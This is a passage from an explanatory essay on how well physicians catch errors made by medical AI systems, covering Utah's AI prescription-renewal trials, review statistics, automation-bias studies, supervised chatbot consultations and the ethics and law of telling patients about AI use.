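- has impaired organs, a weakened immune system or another reason to avoid the drugs.

For the first 100 patients, two Utah-licensed physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them weekly. After that, physicians check at least 10% each month. The licensing board chose a physician to oversee the reviews.

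Unlike Doctronic, Nolla has a numerical target. It can apply to leave the first stage only if physicians have agreed with its AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has never missed a "hard stop", a rule, such as the one on pregnancy, that requires it to refuse or refer a patient. A serious adverse event would pause autonomous prescribing and restore review of every prescription.

Nolla claims more than 96% agreement with doctors in its own tests (NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*). But 95 agreements in 100 cases would be weak evidence that the system meets the target, because the true rate could plausibly be as low as 89%. The AI office says the requirement covers "hundreds of cases", which would give a firmer estimate but is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. The pregnancy rule depends on the patient's questionnaire answers. If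 she leaves out a pregnancy, the physicians reading her answers will probably miss it too.

This trial is less risky than Doctronic's, since the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A weekly review would usually come soon enough to stop a cream that irritates a patient's skin. As of December 2026 the trial was two months old and had no known results. It runs for a year, and the state can renew it for up to two more.

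### What the review phases can show

If *n* reviews find no serious errors, the 3/*n* rule approximates the highest rate of serious errors that is still plausible, with 95% confidence. The table applies the rule's exact form, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), to each stage of the trials. It also gives the chance that a harm occurring once in 1,000 prescriptions would appear at all. It assumes one prescription per patient and Doctronic's original plan of 250 reviews in total.

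| Reviews completed | Prescriptions | Upper bound if doctors find no serious error | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first stage | 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| Doctronic, phase one | 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| Nolla, first two stages | 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| Doctronic, phases one and two | 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |

Phase one is good at finding common faults. If the AI made a serious error in 1 renewal in 100, there would be a 92% chance of seeing at least one such error in phase one's 250 renewals. But even if none appeared, the true rate could still be 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. A harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would probably not appear until the AI was issuing prescriptions by itself.

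Requiring 250 reviews in each group of drugs makes rare harms considerably more likely to appear during review. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and metabolic. If the state uses the same groups, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals in advance, and a 1-in-1,000 harm that could occur with any drug would have about a 90% chance of appearing at least once. The gain is smaller for a fault that affects only one medicine, because a drug that makes up 2% of the requests in its group would come up about five times in 250 reviews.

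A reviewer also cannot recognise every serious error. She can notice a dangerous dose, but not kidney damage that develops two months later or a test result that neither she nor the AI has seen. To detect such problems, the state would have to track patients' health after their renewals.

Even then, the state would need to compare the results with those of ordinary renewals, including the harm to patients who run out of tablets while they wait. The AI office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The state could randomly assign willing patients to AI renewal or the usual process, then count hospital admissions and missed doses in each group, but Doctronic's agreement does not require this.

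## How well clinicians catch AI errors

Doctors agreed with 91% of the prescription renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended in Utah. That figure does not measure how many dangerous renewals they would have stopped, because a careful reviewer and one who approves everything will both agree with a good AI system most of the time. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the AI is known to be wrong. They also need cases where it is known to be right, to measure how often reviewers change a correct decision to a wrong one.

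### The break-even point

As before, *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. She removes *c* × *e* errors and adds *f* × (1 − *e*) new ones, so review reduces errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If the AI errs in 3% of cases and the reviewer overturns 1% of its correct decisions, she must catch more than 32% of its errors (0.01 × 0.97 ÷ 0.03) to reduce the total number of errors. If the AI errs in 1% of cases and she overturns correct decisions at the same rate, she must catch more than 99%. The threshold rises as the AI improves because she has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake.

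Review can increase the number of errors and still reduce harm, because errors differ in severity. Suppose an AI system errs in 1% of 10,000 renewals, and a reviewer catches half of the errors but overturns 1% of the correct decisions. The AI alone makes 100 errors. After review, 50 of these remain and the reviewer has added 99, for a total of 149. But if each AI error is a dangerous approval that does ten times as much harm as a needless refusal by the reviewer, review reduces the total harm from 1,000 units to 599.

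The table gives the catch rate a reviewer needs if she overturns 1% of correct decisions.

| AI's error rate | Needed if all errors are equally harmful | Needed if an AI error does ten times as much harm as a wrongly overturned decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 32% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99% | 9.9% |
| 0.5% | impossible | 20% |

Because errors differ in severity, review could also reduce their number and still do more harm than good. For example, a clinician might correct mostly trivial mistakes but wrongly refuse one patient the blood thinner he needs.

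### Doctors with AI, and AI alone

Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases and randomly assigned some to use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, alongside ordinary reference tools. Graders scored the physicians' diagnoses, reasoning and choice of next tests. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

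These physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them, and not because they trusted it too much. They often preferred their own answer when the AI had a better one, so their *f* in the formula was high.

A pattern in the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) may explain this. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of the tasks had nothing to do with medicine, but the pattern is what the formula predicts, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI will often disagree with it when it is right.

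Later trials, several of them summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), have found more benefit from doctors working with AI. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on how to treat and manage patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither trial found that physicians with AI reliably beat the AI alone. A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues found that clinicians with a language model outperformed those without one on several measures of diagnosis, though the results varied widely and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

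AI usually helps doctors with written cases. Most of these trials were designed to test that, but someone deciding whether to require prior review needs to know whether doctors improve the AI's results, which is much less clear.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with a newer model. They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient. Then 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases, using ordinary reference tools for two, GPT-5.4 for two and any tool they liked for two. Access to AI improved their plans, but physicians using AI still scored below the leading models working alone.

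Many of the physicians made little use of the AI. Those who did use it averaged fewer than two exchanges per case and often left out its good suggestions. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, those plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they used it. The physicians therefore knew some things the AI had missed, which supports keeping them involved.

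The scoring probably exaggerates the AI's lead. A plan lost marks for every appropriate step it left out, and the grading software often counted a step as missing when the writer had only implied it. That favours a model that lists everything over a doctor who writes briefly.

Written cases also favour the AI because someone has already examined the patient, asked the questions and written up the answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from such cases or from structured tasks, not from consultations in progress. Doctors in these trials have no chance to find out anything that hasn't already been written down.

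### When the advice is wrong

Doctors deferred to machines long before language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which computers misread heart tracings as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. This implies that clinicians rejected about three quarters of the errors. If an AI system errs in only 2% of cases and a reviewer overturns 1% of its correct decisions, she needs to catch 49% of its errors to correct as many as she introduces. A catch rate of three quarters would therefore justify review.

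*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. With each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the ratings up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the rating they were shown was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

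Experience helped, but even very experienced readers gave the wrong rating in about 18% of the cases where the supposed AI was right. With a catch rate of 45.5% and an *f* of 18%, they would improve on an AI system only if it was wrong more than about 28% of the time. This reading of the study is harsh, because neighbouring ratings on the scale can lead to the same treatment, and because real products make fewer errors than the invented one did. Even so, a radiologist who is wrong about 20% of mammograms is not an obvious safeguard for a system that is wrong about 2% of them.

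A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians took part between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the model's ordinary recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

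Physicians given ordinary recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their top choice was the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases with ordinary recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. These averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the whole 14-point gap came from the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in those cases.

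Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The bad advice therefore probably affected those who read it more than the average suggests. However, the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. The AI also made errors in half of the cases, far more than a clinic would tolerate. Such frequent errors might make doctors suspicious, and they would probably be less alert if the system were wrong only once a month.

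Other specialists show the same tendency. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using an AI aid made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence was not related to whether the aid was right, and it was somewhat higher with the aid on, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Applying the formula to one study

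*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate all three quantities in the formula. Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, with the textbook or guideline passages it cited, and could change their own answer.

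The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. This is a success for AI assistance by the usual standard of such studies.

CORA alone would have done better still. The published counts imply that it was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%). The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those 92 (34%). In the 644 decisions where CORA was right, they ended up with a wrong answer 67 times (10.4%), mostly because they stuck with their first choice. To offset those 67 wrong answers, they needed to catch 73% of CORA's errors. They finished with 128 wrong answers, 36 more than if they had copied CORA every time.

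The physicians may have caught so few errors because questions that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for doctors too. In 44 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (48%), the physician's first answer had also been wrong, and in all 44 the final answer was still wrong. When CORA was right, physicians' first answers were wrong only 27% of the time.

This study used Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic can run on its own computers but which isn't the strongest model available. The same system running on GPT-5 answered 93.0% of a larger set of questions correctly. If physicians rejected the GPT-5 version's correct answers as often as they rejected CORA's, they could catch all its errors and still make the results worse. They might well defer more to a stronger model, which would lower *f*, but they would probably also catch fewer of its errors.

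These were exam-style questions, and the physicians were not approving or rejecting decisions for real patients. A dermatologist in a clinic can look at the rash and touch it, but the study shows that she adds little when she has only the same text as the AI. A doctor approving renewals from a queue also has only that text.

### Errors that are not on the page

Catching an error is harder when the AI has left something out. Wu and colleagues tested language models and specialised clinical tools on their Stanford cases, and found that the advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

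A reviewer who reads a plan line by line can spot a wrong drug, but to notice that the plan leaves out a test the patient needs, she has to think about what she would have done herself. The kidney result missing from the blood-pressure renewal was this kind of omission.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that if doctors did nothing, severe harm could result in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the AI systems. Their cases were difficult enough for a doctor to have asked a specialist, so the figure would be lower for routine care. But because doing nothing can also cause harm, a reviewer who rejects a plan has to replace it with another.

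### Losing the skill to disagree

Clinicians may also get worse at catching AI errors over time. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres adopted the AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

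One explanation is that doctors who had become used to the AI searched less carefully when it was off. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. Doctors may also have been busier in the second period. The study is a reason to measure doctors' skills after introducing AI, but it is weak evidence about how much those skills decline.

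If the effect is real, it weakens the case for relying permanently on prior review. A doctor might catch many of an AI system's errors in its first month because she has done the work herself for fifteen years. A doctor who trains alongside the AI and mostly approves its decisions may never acquire the same skill.

### Trials in which AI support improved care

The discouraging results mostly come from studies where a doctor sees an AI's answer and decides whether to accept it. AI has helped more when clinics have used it in other ways.

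In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's marks to guide them. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, with a similar rate of false alarms. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

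In this trial, the AI mainly determined how much attention radiologists gave each image. Radiologists still looked at every mammogram but spent less time on those that were almost certainly normal. The trial shows that AI and radiologists can work well together, but it had no AI-only group, so it does not show how much the radiologists added.

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, an AI tool checked clinicians' work by reading their notes during visits and alerting them when it detected a possible problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped run the study, so a replication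 by another group would be valuable.

Clinicians at Penda formed their own view before the AI commented, and they talked with the patients themselves. This avoids some of the anchoring that occurs when a doctor starts from a finished answer. It also saves the clinic no labour, because a clinician still does the whole job. The study supports assistive AI but provides little evidence about whether a doctor can safely supervise an AI that does the clinician's job.

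Automation bias may also be weaker in practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot assisted patients before they saw a specialist. Software did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the notes would look the same whether they considered its work and made up their own minds or ignored it.

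### Explanations, sources and warnings

Jabbour and colleagues used a deliberately biased AI model to test whether clinicians catch more errors when the AI explains its predictions. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

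Citing sources may even make physicians more likely to abandon a right answer. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer. In some decisions, CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 such decisions where they judged that none of the passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

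In the examples that worried Chanda and colleagues, a passage might concern the right disease or drug but lack the fact that would settle the question. A hurried reader can easily mistake such a passage for proof. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so they cannot be sure that the citations caused the physicians to give in. Hospitals often treat linked sources as the main protection against invented facts, but the result suggests that a link is not enough.

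Warning physicians about the particular case seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such a warning. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The warning told physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and gave each recommendation a score and a traffic-light colour, which the researchers calculated by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

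Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be modest. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, and other models may detect a mistake inserted into a sensible answer more easily than one they would all make. A green light on a shared mistake could make a doctor less likely to question it.

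Wu and colleagues had AI models review or combine one another's advice without a doctor. This reduced potential harm when a strong model did the final review, and teams with models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own work. Some other combinations made the advice worse.

### A physician authorises the AI's proposal

Google researchers have tried changing the reviewer's job. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of AMIE, Google's experimental chatbot for medical consultations.

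The AI interviews the patient by text about her symptoms and history. A second component checks each message before it goes out and rewrites any that would give the patient a diagnosis or tell her what to do about her condition. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads the note and draft, with the full conversation on the same screen. The physician can edit any part of the note before authorising the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. The patient does not learn of any diagnosis or plan until then.

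This is prior review, but it has two advantages over a queue of finished prescriptions. The physician can check the AI's claims against what the patient wrote, and she has an option besides approving or refusing.

The researchers tested the system with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor also went through the same scenario with an early-career physician and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. These clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and other physicians rated the results.

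g-AMIE's top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenarios' designers thought worth asking about, more than either human group. The overseeing physicians accepted its message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Oversight took them about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study.

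The comparison gives the AI an advantage. Doctors don't normally interview patients by text without sharing their opinions, and none of the human participants had trained for it. The researchers acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians.

The overseeing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 scenarios (6.7%) and made it worse in about 13 (21.7%). Judged by diagnosis alone, the physicians fell short of the break-even point, even though they had a well-designed screen and plenty of information. The researchers also compared the edited and unedited notes more broadly and found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or the plans.

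The physicians may have been better reviewers than this suggests. Many of their edits shortened the AI's long notes, for example by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis, and a rater who wanted thoroughness would mark that down. They also consistently corrected facts the AI had made up. In one case, the AI overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician with the conversation in front of her can find that kind of mistake by reading, even if she is no better at diagnosis than the AI.

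The overseeing physician can find the AI's error only if she reads the conversation, and physicians told interviewers that reviewing and editing took considerable effort. Some also wanted to contact the patient themselves, but the test only let them request a follow-up consultation. Independent raters approved of the final decision in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios. When they disapproved, it was mostly because they thought the physician had not edited the notes properly. The 93.3% acceptance rate is therefore a better measure of how willing physicians were to sign than of how well they had reviewed.

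### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of AMIE in a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with an urgent care appointment talked to it by text up to five days before the appointment. This version did discuss possible diagnoses with patients, presenting them as topics to raise with the doctor. The clinic sent the doctor a transcript and a summary before the visit.

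A physician watched every conversation live over a video link. She had to stop the conversation if the patient asked to stop, or if she saw a risk that the patient would harm himself or others, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential clinical harm. Afterwards she talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but they addressed the patient three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that the date of a past operation was still in the future.

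No stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%, by the 3/*n* rule. The clinic had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing the chatbot's limits. Two of the three remarks concerned emergencies, but no patient turned out to need emergency care, so the study could not show how AMIE would handle someone who did.

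AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and its first choice was right in 56%. Raters who did not know which was which judged AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as good overall as the clinic doctors', but the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage there because they had examined the patient and could open the medical record, which AMIE could not do. Most trials with written cases don't give doctors that extra information.

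Watching every conversation live also takes a physician's time, so it suits a trial better than a busy clinic. Less time-consuming oversight depends on doctors reading what the AI sends them. Doctors returned surveys for 60 visits, and for 16 of those they said they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. The researchers emailed these documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, and connecting it might solve much of the problem.

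The low number of interventions is good news about AMIE, but the supervisors saw too few errors to show how well they would catch one. A clinic could measure this by adding a few known errors to its reviewers' ordinary work and making sure that none reached a patient. If a reviewer caught 12 of 40 planted errors, her catch rate would be around 30%, which the clinic could compare with the rate at which she overturned correct decisions. She would have to know that such tests took place, though not which cases were tests. Knowing about the tests might be enough to make her open the laboratory results.

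## Whether to tell patients when AI advises their clinician

Clinicians miss many of AI's mistakes, so a patient may want to know when AI has influenced his doctor's advice. In Cohen's example, a surgeon recommends removing a man's prostate without saying that she relied on an AI system's analysis of his age, the size of his tumour and other details in his record. The AI only advised her, and she could have recommended monitoring instead.

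### How courts might treat the surgeon's silence

Cohen thinks American law would probably not hold the surgeon liable. No case law addressed the question when he wrote in 2020, so he compared AI with things courts had already considered.

A surgeon deciding how to treat a patient draws on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and her last thirty patients. Nobody expects her to list these sources, and a patient would find it odd if she did. If AI is one more source of this kind, she need not mention it either.

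But a patient would want to know if his surgeon had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Cohen replies that the surgeon would have no reason to believe the toy, but may have good evidence that an AI system is accurate even if she cannot explain how it works. Doctors recommend aspirin on the same basis. This suggests a rule that doctors must disclose their use of AI only if nobody has properly tested it.

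AI looks more like a substitute doctor if the surgeon adopts its answer automatically. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient expected one urologist to operate on him, but two of that doctor's colleagues operated instead. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that he could sue. Cohen imagines a patient who goes to a famous diagnostician and unknowingly gets a junior colleague's diagnosis. A court might let that patient sue too, though most cases concern who performed an operation, not who recommended it.

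Courts have also required doctors to disclose some conflicts of interest. In *Moore v. Regents of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without saying that he intended to develop a cell line from it. An AI system that a hospital bought to save money might raise a similar concern if it steered patients towards cheaper treatment. Doctors' inexperience is a weaker comparison, because most courts have refused to require doctors to disclose it, although Wisconsin's highest court held in 1996 that a surgeon should have revealed how little experience he had of a difficult brain operation. A patient could more easily sue a surgeon who falsely denied using AI when asked, but few patients know to ask.

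Cohen would extend the duty to disclose AI to two situations. In one, a hospital policy or an insurer's rule makes it hard for the doctor to depart from the AI's recommendation. The patient then thinks he is getting his doctor's judgement when she has little freedom to use it. In the other, the doctor has no good reason to believe the recommendation is correct.

Cohen also asks about a surgeon who overrules the AI without telling the patient. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues argue in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026) that she need not mention it, because patients already trust doctors to weigh conflicting test results and expect them to have the final say. They base this on interviews with 20 members of patient advisory councils in one hospital network. Their view is reasonable for small disagreements. But if a well-tested system recommends monitoring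 and the surgeon wants to operate, the AI's recommendation is close to a dissenting second opinion, and many patients would want to hear about it before having their prostate removed.

### Risk of error and bias

A doctor can wrong a patient without breaking the law, so whether doctors have an ethical duty to disclose AI is a separate question from whether the law requires it. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, examines four arguments for an ethical duty, based on risk, rights, material information and autonomy, and rejects them all. He asks whether a doctor who stays silent does something wrong, not whether telling the patient would be better.

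Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, argues that even the best "black-box" AI carries risks of cyberattack, systematic bias and a mismatch between its assumptions and the patient's situation. He argues that, in some circumstances, a doctor who hides these risks from a patient either undermines the patient's consent or breaches a more general duty to warn.

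Hatherley seems right to reply that Kiener's side exaggerates the danger of cyberattack. People can alter a scan to fool an AI system, but they are more likely to do so to commit insurance fraud than to hurt a patient, and simple software can usually detect the change. Ransomware has shut down operating theatres, yet nobody asks doctors to warn patients about it.

His reply about unreliable systems is less convincing. He says that hospitals should restrict them or not use them, and that asking patients to accept the risk lets hospitals and developers avoid fixing it. But some risk remains after everyone has done their job. Surgeons warn patients about paralysis even when the hospital has taken every precaution. However, the patient also needs to know how the risk compares with that of care without AI. If AI halves the chance that a doctor will miss a tumour, a warning that mentions only the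 AI's errors would mislead the patient.

Hatherley also sees a double standard, because doctors do not disclose their own racial or other biases. But doctors can seldom measure their own biases, whereas developers can measure how accurate a system is for different groups. Cohen gives the example of a system that recommends breast cancer care but was trained on too few African-American women. He suggests that doctors might have to tell African-American patients that its advice may be less accurate for them. If a hospital knows about such a weakness, doctors' unmeasured biases are a poor reason to hide it.

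The argument from risk therefore supports telling patients about a known weakness that affects them. It does not support announcing every AI system.

### A right to refuse

Patients cannot refuse AI if they do not know their clinician is using it. Ploug and Holm defend a right to refuse the use of AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. They base it on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as a fear that a few companies will come to control diagnosis.

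Hatherley objects that this would let patients refuse far too much. Many people had rational concerns about managed care, in which American insurers limit treatment to control costs, but patients had no right to refuse it. A right to refuse AI would also become expensive as manufacturers build AI into X-ray and ECG machines, because hospitals would have to maintain a second set of equipment without it.

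The example of managed care helps Hatherley's opponents more than he realises. According to Cohen, the American Medical Association required doctors to disclose financial incentives that might limit the treatments they offered, so patients who could not refuse managed care could still expect to hear about it. Similarly, a patient who has no right to a scan without AI could, if told about the AI, seek a second opinion elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, because managed care gave doctors a reason to act against their patients' interests and most medical AI does not. But Hatherley's objection only defeats a duty to provide an alternative to AI, not a duty to tell patients that AI is being used.

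*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that patients have strong claims over what happens to their bodies and their health information, but weaker ones over the tools a doctor uses to think. How seriously to take a refusal therefore depends on the patient's reason. A patient who does not want an outside company to receive her record has a stronger case than one who simply dislikes computers.

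### Whether AI's role is material

Findley and colleagues argue that information is material if it would change many patients' decisions, and that knowing AI was involved would do so. Hatherley raises four objections to this argument.

He begins with Cohen's point that doctors do not have to disclose their other sources. But a textbook, unlike the AI, does not examine a particular man's record and choose surgery for him. A closer comparison is a junior doctor who adopts a senior colleague's diagnosis without understanding it, and Cohen is unsure whether that doctor should tell the patient.

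Hatherley's second objection is that patients' reactions cannot determine what doctors ought to say. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but he would have no duty to tell them he is gay. This example rules out relying on surveys alone. Doctors may still have a duty to disclose AI, though, because an AI system's accuracy affects the quality of their advice and their sexuality does not.

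He also says that people may avoid algorithms, but that nobody has shown they avoid doctors who use them. There is now some evidence against this. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites a survey in which 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, though this doesn't mean they would refuse an operation.

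Finally, Hatherley argues that avoiding an algorithm that outperforms people is irrational, so a reasonable patient would not do it. This assumes that the AI is better for the patient in question, which someone with a rare disease may reasonably doubt.

A more useful test is whether the AI changed the recommendation. If the surgeon would have recommended removing the prostate anyway, the patient loses little by not hearing about the AI. If she would have recommended monitoring, he is about to have an operation because of the software, and that would almost certainly matter to him. She can tell whether the AI changed her recommendation only if she forms her own view before looking at the AI's.

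### Values and explanations

The argument from autonomy starts with the goals built into AI systems. For example, Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by survival. Hatherley adds the example of DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses to control blood sugar. Tight control makes dangerously low blood sugar more likely, and some patients would rather avoid that risk.

Hatherley answers that a doctor who knows the system's goal can still discuss the options properly with her patient. He adds that a textbook recommending tight blood-sugar control contains the same value judgement, and doctors do not have to name their textbooks. Knowing the goal may be difficult, since McDougall objected that Watson's was hard to see. But Hatherley is right that a patient learns nothing about values from hearing "I used AI". The patient needs to hear which goal the recommendation puts first,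 survival or blood-sugar control, whether it came from software or a textbook.

Opaque systems raise another problem for autonomy, because the doctor may be unable to explain why the AI chose one diagnosis over another. Hatherley doubts this will happen often, and says disclosure would not help if it did, because the doctor could still only say that the AI told her so. But a patient who knows his doctor cannot explain a diagnosis has a good reason to ask another doctor.

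### Three purposes of notice

*Patient Consent and The Right to Notice and Explanation of AI Systems* (Hurley, Lang and Kostick-Quenet, 2025) separates three purposes of telling patients about AI: to inform them about their care, to educate them and promote trust, and to meet the standard for informed consent.

These purposes require different kinds of notice. A sentence on a hospital's website may be enough to inform patients, but they will not learn much from it. Building trust probably takes a conversation, which can happen after the decision. If notice is part of informed consent, it has to come before the decision, while the patient can still choose differently.

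Hatherley's objections are mostly about consent and whether it is wrong not to tell patients about AI, so a hospital could accept them all and still tell patients in order to increase trust. It would then have to check that the notices increase trust, because they could also alarm people.

### Why doctors do not announce every tool

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, the World Health Organization says that doctors should include AI in the consent process and that patients who refuse AI should not lose access to essential services. It also says there is no precedent for asking patients to consent to a technology used in diagnosis or treatment.

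Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, disputes parts of this guidance and argues that existing British consent law is adequate. Under *Montgomery*, doctors must disclose material risks, and using AI does not in itself create one. If surgery with an AI-assisted robot is as safe as ordinary keyhole surgery, the robot is another instrument, and surgeons do not ask patients to approve their instruments. Anaesthetists likewise choose how to measure the amount of blood the heart pumps without listing the options for the patient.

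Pruski's best example is laboratory testing. Patients agree to a blood test without being told that a machine will analyse the sample, and would probably be refused if they demanded that a person do it by hand. They can rely on the result because regulators check the equipment, the laboratory and its staff. Pruski wants similar checks for AI, because most patients lack the technical knowledge to find its faults by asking questions.

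The comparison works best for AI that measures something. A second machine can check a blood analyser's potassium reading. The surgeon's system, however, recommends an operation that some patients would not want even if its prediction were perfect. Regulators can check the prediction, but they cannot decide for the patient whether a lower risk of cancer is worth incontinence.

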